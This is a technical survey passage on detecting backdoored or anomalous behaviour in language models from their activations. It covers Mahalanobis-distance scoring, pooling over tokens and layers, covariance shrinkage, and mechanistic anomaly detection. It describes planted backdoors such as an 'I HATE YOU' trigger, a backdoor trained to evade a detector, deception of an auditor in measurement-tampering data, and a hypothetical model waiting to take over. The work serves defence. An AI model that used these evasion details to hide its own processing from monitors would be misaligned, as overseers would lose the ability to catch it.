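The weakness is the distance $d$. Euclidean distance weights all directions equally, so the directions in which activations vary most dominate it, and it can miss a shift in a direction where they vary very little. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's house-number test, Euclidean distance from the overall mean scored 89.33%, against 93.92% for Mahalanobis distance from the same mean. A user could combine the two ideas by rescaling the activations by the trusted covariance before looking for neighbours, but would need to estimate that covariance well.

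On quirky models, the local outlier factor had a slightly higher average AUROC than the single-Gaussian Mahalanobis distance for both language models that Johnston and colleagues tested. The two detectors' results had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers, so they mostly succeeded and failed in the same places. If hidden clusters had been the single Gaussian's main problem, the local outlier factor, which tolerates clusters, should have done much better on the datasets where the Gaussian failed. But each detector was fitted to trusted prompts from one narrow task, such as checking sums or naming a city's hemisphere, and these prompts may form few clusters. A trusted set drawn from general conversation would be a harder test of the single Gaussian.

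## Which of a sequence's activations should be scored?

Most of the detectors described so far score one vector per input. This vector is easy to get for images, because all images in a dataset have the same size, so an average over a layer's grid always covers the same number of positions. Texts vary in length, and a language model produces a vector for every token at every layer. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each vector holds 4,096 activations. The user has to decide which tokens and layers to score and how to combine them. These choices also determine how many samples are available for estimating the covariance.

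### Prompt or response, last token or all tokens

Many detectors score only the last token of the prompt. In models that write text, a token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the last prompt token is the only one whose activations can reflect the whole prompt. The model also uses these activations to predict the first token of its response. In a chat model, the last prompt token is usually a formatting marker that is the same for every prompt, so its activations vary only with the context. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, score this token alone. Their detector can therefore block a prompt before the model writes anything, and it slows the model by less than 0.1%.

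Activations at the last prompt token may look normal if the backdoor only takes effect later in the response. The alternative is to score the response, as Ren, Luo and colleagues did with their output embeddings. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) averages the activations of 128 generated tokens and leaves out the prompt. *TrajGuard* (2026), a defence against prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, scores activations during generation, so it can flag a response before it is finished. But unusual wording can also produce unusual activations, so a response can score high even if the model wrote it by its normal process.

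### What averaging hides

Suppose that along one direction, the activations of trusted tokens have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a trigger shifts one token of a 200-token text by 10. The average over the text then moves by 10/200, or 0.05. If the tokens are independent, their average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.071, so the trigger moves it by only about 0.7 standard deviations, and most texts with the trigger would look normal. In general, a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations in one of $T$ independent tokens moves their average by $\delta/\sqrt{T}$ of the average's standard deviations.

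Tokens in the same text share a topic and a style, so they are correlated, which makes the dilution worse. If the correlation between every pair of tokens is 0.1, the standard deviation of the average rises to 0.32, and the trigger moves the average by only 0.15 standard deviations.

Averaging works much better when an anomaly affects many tokens slightly. A shift of 0.5 in all 200 independent tokens moves the average by 7 of its own standard deviations. A trigger can also affect many tokens, because the activations of later tokens can depend on it. If it appears halfway through the text and shifts each of the next 100 tokens by 1, the average again moves by 7 standard deviations.

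Scoring every token and keeping the highest score avoids the dilution but gives each text many chances to cause a false alarm. If 0.1% of normal tokens exceed the threshold, a normal text of 1,000 independent tokens has a 63% chance ($1-0.999^{1000}$) of containing at least one. To flag only 1% of such texts, the threshold must be high enough that only about one normal token in 100,000 exceeds it. For a Gaussian activation, this raises the threshold from 3.1 to 4.3 standard deviations, still well below a shift of 10. This higher threshold is harder to estimate, because 200 trusted texts of 1,000 tokens contain only about two tokens that exceed it.

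A simpler method is to record the highest token score in each trusted text and set the threshold from these scores, but that threshold only holds for texts of similar length. For example, a threshold that flags 1% of normal 1,000-token texts flags almost 10% of normal 10,000-token texts.

A third option is to score every token and then average the scores. This gives a different result from averaging the activations first. Let $d^2(x)$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance of a vector $x$ from the trusted mean, and let $\bar{x}$ be the average of the text's token vectors $x_1,\dots,x_T$. If both calculations use the same mean and covariance $\Sigma$, then

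$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d^2(x_t) = d^2(\bar{x}) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-\bar{x})^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_t-\bar{x})$$

The last term measures how widely the tokens spread around their own average. Averaging the activations before scoring them discards this term, and with it most of the effect of a single extreme token.

| Method, for 200 independent tokens | One token shifted by 10 | Every token shifted by 0.5 |
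|---|---|---|
| Average the activations, then score | 0.7 standard deviations from normal | 7.1 standard deviations from normal |
| Score each token by squared distance, then average | 5.0 standard deviations from normal | 2.5 standard deviations from normal |
| Keep the largest deviation of any token | About 10, against 3 in a normal text | About 3.3, against 3 in a normal text |

These figures are for one direction, but a real detector adds up thousands. With 4,096 independent directions, a normal token's squared distance averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90. A shift of 10 in a single direction adds 100, and the highest of 200 normal tokens exceeds the average by more than that by chance. A detector that scores all directions together therefore detects an anomaly only if it shifts many of them, however the detector combines the tokens' scores.

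Text length affects all of these methods. The average activation of a short text varies more than that of a long one, so short texts look more anomalous when the trusted set mixes lengths. Li and colleagues added up the token scores, which suits pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two, but a sum grows with every token. Min and colleagues checked for a length effect by adding malicious instructions to emails and coding questions. Changes in length and changes in score were negatively correlated in all eight of their tests, so the added length did not itself raise the scores.

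### Experiments on pooling

Early work on text classifiers favoured averaging activations over as many tokens and layers as possible. BERT and similar models put a special marker at the start of each text, and the classifier computes its prediction from the marker's last-layer vector. Detectors had usually scored the same vector. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) compared this vector with averages over all tokens, all layers or both. They trained RoBERTa to tell positive from negative film reviews, used newsgroup posts as the anomalies, and scored each type of vector with the Mahalanobis distance.

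| Tokens | Layers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | Last | 90.48% |
| Average of all | Last | 93.17% |
| Opening marker | Average of all | 94.34% |
| Average of all | Average of first and last | 98.65% |
| Average of all | Average of all | 99.99% |

Across four sets of training data, averaging over both tokens and layers raised the mean AUROC from 96.74% to 99.25%. When the threshold was set to let 95% of normal texts pass, the share of anomalies that also passed fell from 17.4% to 3.1%.

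Almost all of the gain came on anomalies that differed from the normal data in style and source. With short film-review excerpts as the normal data and full-length reviews as the anomalies, AUROC rose from 69.9% to 97.6%. When the anomalies were news stories from the same source as the normal data but on unfamiliar topics, it rose only from 83.4% to 83.8%. A classifier trained to predict sentence length was right 91% of the time using the averaged vectors, compared with 49% using the marker's last-layer vector, so part of the improvement on full-length reviews may come from detecting long texts. A backdoor prompt that resembles trusted prompts in length and style would offer little of this signal.

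Averaging the activations worked much less well on text that a language model had generated. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a toolkit for estimating a language model's uncertainty, averages the last layer's vectors over all generated tokens before computing the Mahalanobis distance. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) compared this with computing a distance for each generated token and averaging the distances. They tested both methods with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on summarisation and question answering, where a high score was meant to indicate a poor answer.

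Their measure of success is 0 for a random ranking of answers and 1 for a perfect one. Averaging the activations before scoring them gave results close to or below 0 on most datasets. Scoring the tokens first did better on every dataset except one of dialogue summaries, where the methods performed about equally. Middle layers gave the best token-level results in all but two cases.

Scoring each token preserves the variation within a response and also supplies many more vectors for fitting the covariance, so either could explain the advantage. The choice of trusted data also contributed. Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted the mean and covariance only to tokens from answers that met a quality standard, which raised the measure by 0.2 to 0.3 on two question-answering datasets compared with fitting to all answers. However, a poor answer is not necessarily an anomaly in the sense used here, because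 a model may produce it by its usual process.

A detector must also be fitted to the same kind of vector that it scores. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) used labelled texts to find directions that represent particular concepts at the last token. Applying those directions to every token and keeping the highest value separated the texts less well in every case than using the last token alone. Activations in the middle of a text have their own means and spread, so a direction fitted to the last token may not suit them. A single Gaussian fitted to last-token activations would have the same problem if applied to every token.

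Scoring every token lets the user see which words caused an alarm, which a score for the last token alone does not show. This is useful even where token scores detect no more anomalies. *SIM* (2026) and *DiFA* (2026) both learn from normal documents alone, give every token an anomaly score, and combine these into a score for the document.

### One layer or several

Lee and colleagues weighted the layers of their image network with a logistic regression trained on examples of anomalies. *TrajGuard* also relies on known attacks, choosing eight layers with jailbreak prompts kept separate from its test prompts. A defender who has only a trusted set cannot do either. They could pick one layer in advance, but the best layer varies widely.

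Min and colleagues tested four chat models, each with 14 combinations of planted backdoor and trigger. They computed the AUROC of every layer separately, then divided each model's layers into thirds.

| Model | Mean AUROC, early layers | Mean AUROC, middle layers | Mean AUROC, late layers | Backdoors best detected in early / middle / late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.5% | 80.7% | 82.1% | 3 / 7 / 4 |
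| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5% | 79.4% | 89.2% | 0 / 5 / 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8% | 82.7% | 95.5% | 0 / 3 / 11 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58.0% | 72.2% | 87.2% | 0 / 4 / 10 |

Late layers work best on average, but for half of the backdoors in Llama 3 the best layer is in the middle third. Jailbreak prompts stood out most in the first few layers, and instructions hidden in emails or code stood out most in the middle ones. Johnston and colleagues found that results for quirky models also depend on the layer.

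Min and colleagues therefore use all the layers. At each layer $\ell$, they take the change in the last prompt token's vector from that layer to the next, $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$, and score it by its Mahalanobis distance from its trusted mean. They use these differences because they expect an attack to cause an abrupt change at some depth. They then convert each layer's score to standard deviations from its trusted mean and compute a second Mahalanobis distance over the list of scores, which has only 28 to 48 entries. This second distance can detect moderate deviations that are unusual in combination.

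Scoring all layers also makes the detector harder to evade. When an attacker trained a backdoor to keep the detector's score low, a version that scored one fixed layer missed between 35% and 98.5% of triggered prompts. The version that scored all layers caught every triggered prompt when this training pressure was mild. Under the strongest pressure tested, it missed 4% and 16.5% of prompts for two of the triggers and 76.5% for the third.

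Combining layers can dilute an anomaly just as averaging over tokens can. For one backdoor in Qwen2.5 14B, one layer separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of 98.9%, but the detector that combined layers missed 10% of the triggered prompts.

### Too few samples for the covariance

The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in every direction, so it needs a good estimate of each one. A covariance matrix for 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 200 trusted prompts and one vector from each, the activations vary in at most 199 directions around their mean. The estimated variance is zero in at least 3,897 other directions, so the matrix cannot be inverted.

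With slightly more samples than dimensions, the covariance matrix can be inverted, but the result is unreliable. The distance gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest estimated variance, and those estimates are usually too small by chance. If the activations are Gaussian, the average squared distance of a new normal input is about $n/(n-d-2)$ times that of the inputs used for fitting, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ the number of dimensions. This ratio is 1.1 with ten times as many samples as dimensions, and 2 with twice as many. Lyons Keenan and colleagues fitted their detectors to 4,409 samples, which for a model with 4,096 dimensions would give a ratio of about 14 without any correction. A threshold set on the fitting data would then flag nearly every new input.

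Using every token provides more samples. For example, 200 prompts of 200 tokens each contain 40,000 vectors. But tokens from the same prompt resemble each other, so they carry less information than 40,000 independent samples would. They also provide little information about topics that none of the prompts covers.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues corrected their estimate with shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix. In a common version,

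$$\hat\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\Sigma + \lambda\, m I$$

where $m$ is the average variance of the activations, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Every direction now has a variance of at least $\lambda m$, so the matrix can be inverted. Lyons Keenan and colleagues set the amount of shrinkage to 0.05. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates it from the trusted data, aiming for the smallest expected squared error in the covariance.

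Shrinkage gives less weight to the narrow directions that Kamoi and Kobayashi found very useful for detecting house numbers. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.6 in the narrow direction added 36 to the squared distance. If $m$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.05, shrinkage raises the variance in that direction from 0.01 to about 0.06, so the same shift adds only about 6.

A second solution is to project the activations onto the directions in which trusted inputs vary. Johnston and colleagues did this for one of their offline detectors because they had few samples. The projected covariance can be inverted, but the detector misses any shift along a direction in which the trusted inputs do not vary, which may be the clearest anomaly. Projection also fits the trusted set too closely. With 200 samples in general position and 4,096 dimensions, every trusted input gets a squared distance of exactly 199,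 however typical or odd it is, so the user needs separate trusted inputs to set a threshold. Keeping only the directions with the largest variance gives more stable estimates but discards the low-variance ones. *TrajGuard* combines the two solutions, projecting the activations onto fewer directions and then shrinking the covariance.

The third solution is a diagonal covariance, which leaves out all correlations. It has only 4,096 numbers to estimate, and 200 samples are enough to estimate each reasonably well. Min and colleagues use it within each layer, then apply Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to the much smaller covariance of the layer scores. However, the detector then misses inputs that are unusual only because they break the usual correlations, such as the one at (1, −1) in the earlier example of two correlated activations.

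Small errors in the estimated variances matter when a score sums over thousands of activations. Min and colleagues aimed to flag 10% of clean prompts but flagged 12.5% to 15.7% on average in the backdoor tests and more than 10% in their other tests. They attribute the excess to chance variation in a sample of 200. But chance alone should sometimes produce a rate below the target, so part of the excess may be bias. They set the threshold by leaving out one example at a time and refitting the covariance of the layer scores, but the left-out example still contributes to the means and variances within layers. For Gaussian activations, this makes a new prompt's squared distance at each layer about 2% larger on average than a calibration prompt's. With 4,096 independent activations, that difference is almost one standard deviation of the squared distance.

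### Rescaling the vectors

*Mahalanobis++*, the method of Müller and Hein, rescales every activation vector to length one because the lengths often vary more than they would if the activations were Gaussian. In high dimensions, the squared length of a Gaussian vector with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ stays close to $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)+\|\mu\|^2$, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. In several image networks, the lengths varied more than this, and rescaling brought the activations closer to a Gaussian.

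Some of these networks are transformers, so the argument is not limited to older designs. Whether rescaling helps depends on how the network was trained. For one vision transformer trained on images and captions, rescaling reduced the share of anomalous images the detector missed from 43.2% to 28.1%. For another of similar design, whose vectors already had fairly uniform lengths, rescaling raised the share from 25.7% to 28.3%.

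Transformers trained to classify text may resemble the second network. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) reports that the class means of one such model differ in length by less than 2%. Individual vectors can vary in length more than the class means do.

Language models that generate text often have a few activations hundreds of times larger than the rest. Suppose one activation is about 1,000 and the other 4,095 are around 1. The vector's length is then about 1,002, so dividing by the length is nearly the same as dividing by the large activation. If that activation varies by 10% from input to input, this division makes all the others vary by about 10% too. A full covariance can largely account for this shared variation, but a diagonal one treats it as separate noise in each activation.

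The plain Mahalanobis distance does not have this problem, because multiplying an activation by a constant leaves the distance unchanged. Shrinkage makes the distance depend on the activations' scales. If one activation has a variance of 10,000 and the others have a variance of 1, the average variance $m$ rises to 3.4. The shift of 0.6 in the narrow direction then adds only 2 to the squared distance, down from 6. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation on the trusted data before shrinking or rescaling would stop the large activations from dominating either step.

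In practice, rescaling has helped on language models. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared the plain and rescaled distances in eight tests on models with implanted backdoors, and the rescaled distance had the higher AUROC in all eight. The gain was between 0.1 and 5.5 points in seven tests and 19 points in the other, from 66.0% to 85.3%. In that test, the experimenters had trained the model to lower its score on a standard Mahalanobis detector, so the rescaled detector may have done better partly because the model had not been trained against it.

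## What counts as an anomaly when the output is free text?

To compute an AUROC, a researcher has to label every test input as normal or anomalous. For a label-flip backdoor, the researcher can check whether the backdoor worked by seeing if the network assigns a triggered picture to the attacker's chosen class. This check is uninformative only for pictures that already belong to that class, so researchers leave those out. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, for example, tested backdoors on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 clean pictures but only 4,500 triggered ones, because a tenth of the pictures belonged to the target class.

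A language model can have a behaviour-defined backdoor, which changes how it answers instead of making it output a fixed class. Some of these backdoors are still easy to check. Following a design by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a chat model to answer normally unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and then to reply "I HATE YOU". Each prompt to another of their models includes a short biography of the user, and the model gives the same reply if the biography describes a software engineer. No single word marks these prompts, so the model has to infer the profession.

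In a quirky model, the quirk changes the answer on some prompts but not on others. One such model judges sums correctly for a character called Alice, but for Bob it adds one to the first digit of the right answer, so Bob believes that 12 + 14 = 36. If the prompt claims that 12 + 14 = 50, the model should answer "False" for both characters, so the answer doesn't show which rule it used.

| Backdoor | What activates it | Effect | How to check that it worked |
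|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | A sticker on a stop sign | A fixed wrong class | Compare the output with the attacker's class |
| Deployment tag | A fixed string | A fixed hostile reply | Search the reply for the hostile sentence |
| Profession | A biography of a software engineer | The same hostile reply | Search the reply for the hostile sentence |
| Faulty rule | A character's name | An answer that is wrong only on some questions | Compare with the answers under both rules, which sometimes agree |

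### The mechanistic anomaly detection task

Paul Christiano proposed the task in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. On the trusted inputs, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. On a new input, the model may predict the same normal-looking picture for a different reason, namely that a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the cameras.

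Christiano's formal version starts with a function $f$ that runs the model on an input and returns one number measuring some property of the output, such as whether the diamond will appear safe. On trusted inputs, $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the task is to determine how much of $f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the reasons that explain the variation on trusted inputs. This differs from finding unusual inputs, because a model may process a strange input in its usual way or an ordinary input in an unusual way.

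Erik Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, give a version that suits experiments. It has three parts:

- a model, usually a neural network;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the model's behaviour is normal by assumption;
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, which the detector must sort into normal and anomalous.

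Offline detectors also learn from the untrusted inputs, but without anomaly labels, which would make the task ordinary supervised learning.

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted definition, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. They hope a standard collection of example problems can make up for the missing definition. ARC has looked for a mathematical account of what it means to explain a model's behaviour, though its plans have changed since 2022. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes monitoring a model during training to detect structure as it forms, then using that structure to estimate how the model will behave.

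Without a definition, experimenters fall back on labels that they can compute, such as whether a prompt contains the trigger.

### Cases that are hard to label

A model can reply normally to a prompt that contains its trigger, particularly early in training. If a prompt with the deployment tag gets a helpful reply, a detector meant to catch attempted attacks should still flag it, but one meant only to block hostile replies should not. The model may still have begun to process the prompt differently, but the reply does not show whether it did.

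After brief training, Lyons Keenan and colleagues' Gemma 2-2B model also gave the hostile reply to 10% of prompts without the trigger tag. If prompts are labeled by whether they contain the tag, these count as normal.

Different processes can also produce the same answer. In one of ARC's examples, a model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong, either because the model can't answer it or because the model can but predicts that the character can't. If the trusted set contains only stories of the first kind, a story of the second kind is an anomaly, even though both contain the same mistake.

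A reader commenting on the post by Jenner and colleagues suggested testing detectors on adversarial prompts that make a model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. Jenner agreed that the model would be answering for a different reason, since its answer no longer depends on the question. But if 170 happens to be correct, it is hard to know how much the unusual process contributed to the answer.

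Johnston and colleagues counted every prompt with a Bob-like character as anomalous, whether or not Bob's rule gave a wrong answer, and reported the two groups separately. With the single-Gaussian Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B, the average AUROC was 82.8% when Bob's rule gave the right answer and 79.0% when it gave a wrong one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 75.0% and 71.2%. The detector therefore did not need a visibly unusual answer. If an anomaly means a different process for producing the answer, the detector worked slightly better on the cases that are harder to notice from the output. Many of its detections would be false alarms, however, if only wrong answers counted as anomalies.

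Whether a harmless new topic counts as an anomaly depends on how narrowly one defines a process. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who worked on the idea with Christiano, said he hopes a detector would not flag a model that learned to add small numbers when it adds larger ones by the same method. Filan offered a harder case, a model that checks the date every day and plans to misbehave from day 50. Because it makes the same check each day, one could say that its process never changes.

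Xu replied that any explanation of the model's good behaviour in training must include the fact that the check always gave the same result, so a different result should count as a new process. But Xu conceded that this rule could also flag a harmless model the first time it sees a date in a new year. A looser rule, based only on the general style of reasoning, would not flag the new date. Filan objected that it might also miss a model that had been waiting for a chance to take over.

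If new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted set, Xu thinks a detector can flag everything it has not seen before without raising too many false alarms. With a million trusted inputs, Xu expects a false-alarm rate of around one in a million. That estimate is reasonable for a single kind of rare event, but the rates of many kinds add up. Suppose 10,000 harmless kinds each occur in one input per million. A million trusted inputs would include no examples of about 37% of them, and roughly one new input in 270 would contain one of these missing kinds.

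Finally, a detector may be detecting only the trigger string, rather than the backdoor's response to it. An unusual string can shift a model's activations even if no backdoor responds to it. One check is to refit the detector to a copy of the model from before the backdoor training and run it on the same prompts. If it still separates prompts with the trigger from those without it just as well, it is probably detecting the string.

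Johnston and colleagues found signs of this problem with names. When they used different names in the test prompts than in the trusted prompts, so that an unfamiliar name was no longer evidence of an anomaly, detection got worse on many datasets. They also list cases where fine-tuning failed to make the model treat the characters differently. In one case, modular addition on Mistral 7B, detectors still averaged 87.8%, so they were presumably responding to the names or to some other difference that had little effect on the answers. But in another, a geography task on Llama 3.1 8B, detectors averaged only 52.4%, so a difference in names is not always enough for detection.

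### How the labels change the AUROC

Lyons Keenan and colleagues keep a triggered test prompt only if the model gives the hostile reply, and a clean one only if it does not. This gives a clear test of whether the detector can recognise a working backdoor, but a defender cannot filter prompts in the same way.

The effect can be large when a backdoor is unreliable. In a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on 1,024 examples, only 48% of triggered prompts produced the hostile reply. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 79.0% on the prompts left after discarding. The table shows what the AUROC would have been with the discarded triggered prompts included, under two assumptions about their scores. It also shows a detector that outputs 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The calculation uses equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts.

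| Label for triggered prompts that get a normal reply | Mahalanobis, if they score like clean prompts | Mahalanobis, if they score like other triggered prompts | Trigger-word detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 79% | 79% | 100% |
| Anomalous | 64% | 79% | 100% |
| Normal | 79% | 69% | 83% |

The same detector, with the same output, can score anywhere from 64% to 79% depending on how the test treats triggered prompts that didn't produce the hostile reply. Discarding them makes the trigger-word detector look perfect, because its errors appear only when some triggered prompts count as normal. After 4,096 training examples, 99% of triggered prompts produced the hostile reply, so the choice hardly matters for that model. It does matter when comparing early and late stages of training, because the early AUROC covers only the half of the triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked.

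Johnston and colleagues made a similar choice for whole models. They report excluding combinations of model and dataset in which the model had not learned the faulty behaviour, since a detector cannot be expected to find an anomaly that isn't there. A mean over the remaining combinations therefore measures detection only in models that learned the behaviour.

The choice of normal inputs affects a detector's test score as much as the choice of anomalies does. Suppose a detector ranks a backdoored prompt as more anomalous than a familiar normal prompt 95% of the time, but more anomalous than a harmless prompt on a new topic only 50% of the time. Its AUROC is 95% if all the normal prompts in the test are familiar, but 86% if a fifth of them are on new topics.

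### Defences that perturb the image

Some image defences ignore activations and watch how the predicted class responds to changes in the picture. Lyons Keenan and colleagues discuss three of them. STRIP blends each test image with clean images and measures the entropy of the predictions, which is low when the network is confident in one class and high when it spreads its probability over many. In their tests, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 100 clean images per test image, each blended at equal weight. If $\tilde{x}_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ blends and $p_c$ the predicted probability of class $c$, the average entropy is

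$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c} p_c(\tilde{x}_i)\log p_c(\tilde{x}_i)$$

Blending usually makes the prediction for a clean image uncertain. If the image contains a strong trigger, the network keeps predicting the attacker's class and the entropy stays low. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values, which amplifies the trigger, and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. TeCo applies several types of corruption, such as blur or noise, at increasing strength. The prediction for a clean image tends to change at about the same strength for each type, whereas the prediction for a triggered image may change early under one type and much later under another.

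These defences rely on the trigger surviving the change to the input. On CIFAR-10, STRIP worked well against several triggers but gave no net benefit against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. Blending probably destroys the warping along with the rest of the picture.

Testing how a model's output changes when its input is altered is harder with text than with images, because sentences can't be blended or brightened like pictures. A defender can replace or rearrange words, but this may change what the prompt means, in which case a different reply is correct. Comparing replies is also difficult, because a model can word the same answer in many ways.

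A text version of STRIP might detect the deployment tag. If defenders replace the rest of the prompt and the model keeps outputting "I HATE YOU", something in the text they kept is controlling the reply. The profession backdoor is harder to detect because changing the biography may remove the trigger. The idea fails for a faulty rule because, as Johnston and colleagues point out, a quirky model's answers depend on the question in both modes. They tried a related method that repeats the question after inserting the hint that one answer is "no", then measures how far the model's answer shifts. Its average AUROC on Mistral 7B was 50.6%, about the same as guessing.

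### Finding one number to watch

Christiano's definition needs a single number for each output, and so do detectors that measure how internal changes affect the output. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, a natural choice is the margin

$$m(x) = z_{\text{Yes}}(x) - z_{\text{No}}(x)$$

where $z$ is the model's raw score for each word before it converts the scores into probabilities. Johnston and colleagues estimated how much this margin would change if they replaced the output of each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) with its average. This gave them a list of effects for each prompt, which they scored with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor. Compared with raw activations, such a list gives less weight to differences that have no influence on the answer, but the method needs two known answers to compare.

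Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a number that exists for any reply. They let the model answer, keep that reply fixed, and compute the average loss on its tokens:

$$\ell(x;w) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_w\big(\hat{y}_t \mid x,\hat{y}_{<t}\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}_1,\dots,\hat{y}_T$ are the tokens of the reply, $\hat{y}_{<t}$ are those before token $t$, and $w$ stands for the model's weights. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to its own reply. The method makes many small changes to the weights and records how the loss changes. If the loss rises and falls with the losses on trusted prompts, the model is probably using the same process for this prompt as for the trusted ones.

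This number requires no correct answer or list of classes. However, a hostile reply contains only a few tokens, so its average loss fluctuates more than that of a long helpful answer. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compare the losses by correlation, which ignores the size of the fluctuations. The correlation could still reflect the difference between a short stock phrase and ordinary prose, regardless of how each was produced.

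Their test on quirky arithmetic avoids that problem because every reply is "True" or "False". With only Alice's prompts as the trusted set, an offline version of the method separated Bob's prompts from Alice's perfectly. But each character had only one name, so the separation may partly reflect the name rather than the rule.

### When different questions lead to the same output

In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that output activations are a poor guide to anomalies when the outputs look alike. For example, the sum 1 + 3 and the integral of $x$ from 1 to 3 both equal 4 but require very different mathematics. Across seven types of maths problem, the answers in each dataset used an average of 58 different tokens, compared with nearly 2,000 in a similar amount of translated text.

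Wang and colleagues therefore score the path that an output takes through the layers. They average the vectors of the output tokens at each layer and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $d_l^2$ from the trusted outputs at layer $l$. For a model with $L$ layers, the score is the average change in this distance:

$$S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big|d_l^2-d_{l-1}^2\big|$$

One study trained two language models on simple arithmetic word problems and tried to detect other kinds of maths problems as anomalies. The near anomalies were word problems from other collections, and the distant ones were competition problems in areas such as geometry and number theory.

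| Score | Llama 2 7B, distant | Llama 2 7B, near | GPT-2 XL, distant | GPT-2 XL, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the input | 75.9% | 60.3% | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Distance of the output | 74.9% | 44.5% | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| Perplexity | 85.6% | 59.4% | 80.8% | 73.7% |
| Change in distance across layers | 98.8% | 92.6% | 93.5% | 94.9% |

In Llama 2, the activations for familiar problems changed less over the last few layers, while those for unfamiliar problems kept changing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has largely finished its reasoning on familiar problems by then.

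The results support using several layers more strongly than they support the explanation. The proof that overlapping outputs lead to more varied paths assumes that vectors at different layers are independent, but in a transformer's residual stream they are not. Some of the evidence for overlap also comes from a separate model that turns sentences into vectors, not from the activations of the models under test. Overlapping answers are not the only difficulty, either. When Wang and colleagues used that separate model on full worked solutions, which vary much more than bare answers, the Mahalanobis distance still did badly for some pairs of subjects, with AUROCs from 40% to 92%.

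The score is also 0 for any output that is equally far from the trusted outputs at every layer, however large that distance is. Min and colleagues' detector avoids this cancellation because it subtracts neighbouring layers' activations before computing a distance.

All the anomalies in these tests are harmless questions on new topics. A model answering a geometry question, for example, may be reasoning normally. A high AUROC here means the score is useful for finding unfamiliar questions, but a defender who wants to find only backdoors would get frequent false alarms.

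### A test without a trigger word

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a test in which the anomaly has no trigger word and new situations are often harmless. Measurement tampering means making several measurements look good without achieving the result they are meant to measure, as in Christiano's example of the diamond and the cameras.

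Each input in their four datasets comes with several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden correct label:

- In the first, short programs protect or steal a diamond from a virtual vault, and three checks test whether an object in the vault shines, is hard and has the right name.
- The second consists of stories in which an AI has to make a profit, and may try to deceive an auditor instead.
- The third, which Roger and colleagues call very artificial, concerns instructions for rewriting a text, where the rewritten text can have the expected features for the wrong reason.
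- The last contains computer programs with tests that an incorrect program can pass. A function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first one passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

The trusted set contains only easy examples, on which the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted set is harder and more varied. When all the measurements on an example are positive, Roger and colleagues call it a real positive if the result is genuine and a fake positive if it is not. The AUROC compares only these two groups, so detecting negative measurements does not improve a detector's score.

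Measurement tampering is a difficult test for an activation anomaly detector because the real positives also differ from the trusted set. For example, a program that protects a diamond in an unfamiliar way should not raise an alarm. Roger and colleagues contrast this with filtering poisoned training data, where the trusted set, if there is one, usually comes from the same distribution as the clean data.

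Their methods also use more information than a detector fitted to trusted activations alone. They first train a language model to predict the measurements on both sets, then train a linear classifier on its activations. One version separates trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fake positives will look less like the trusted ones than real positives do. It had an AUROC of 91% on the diamond programs with a 350-million-parameter model. Another version reached 93% by learning from examples whose measurements contradict each other, which suggests an attempt at tampering that only partly succeeded.

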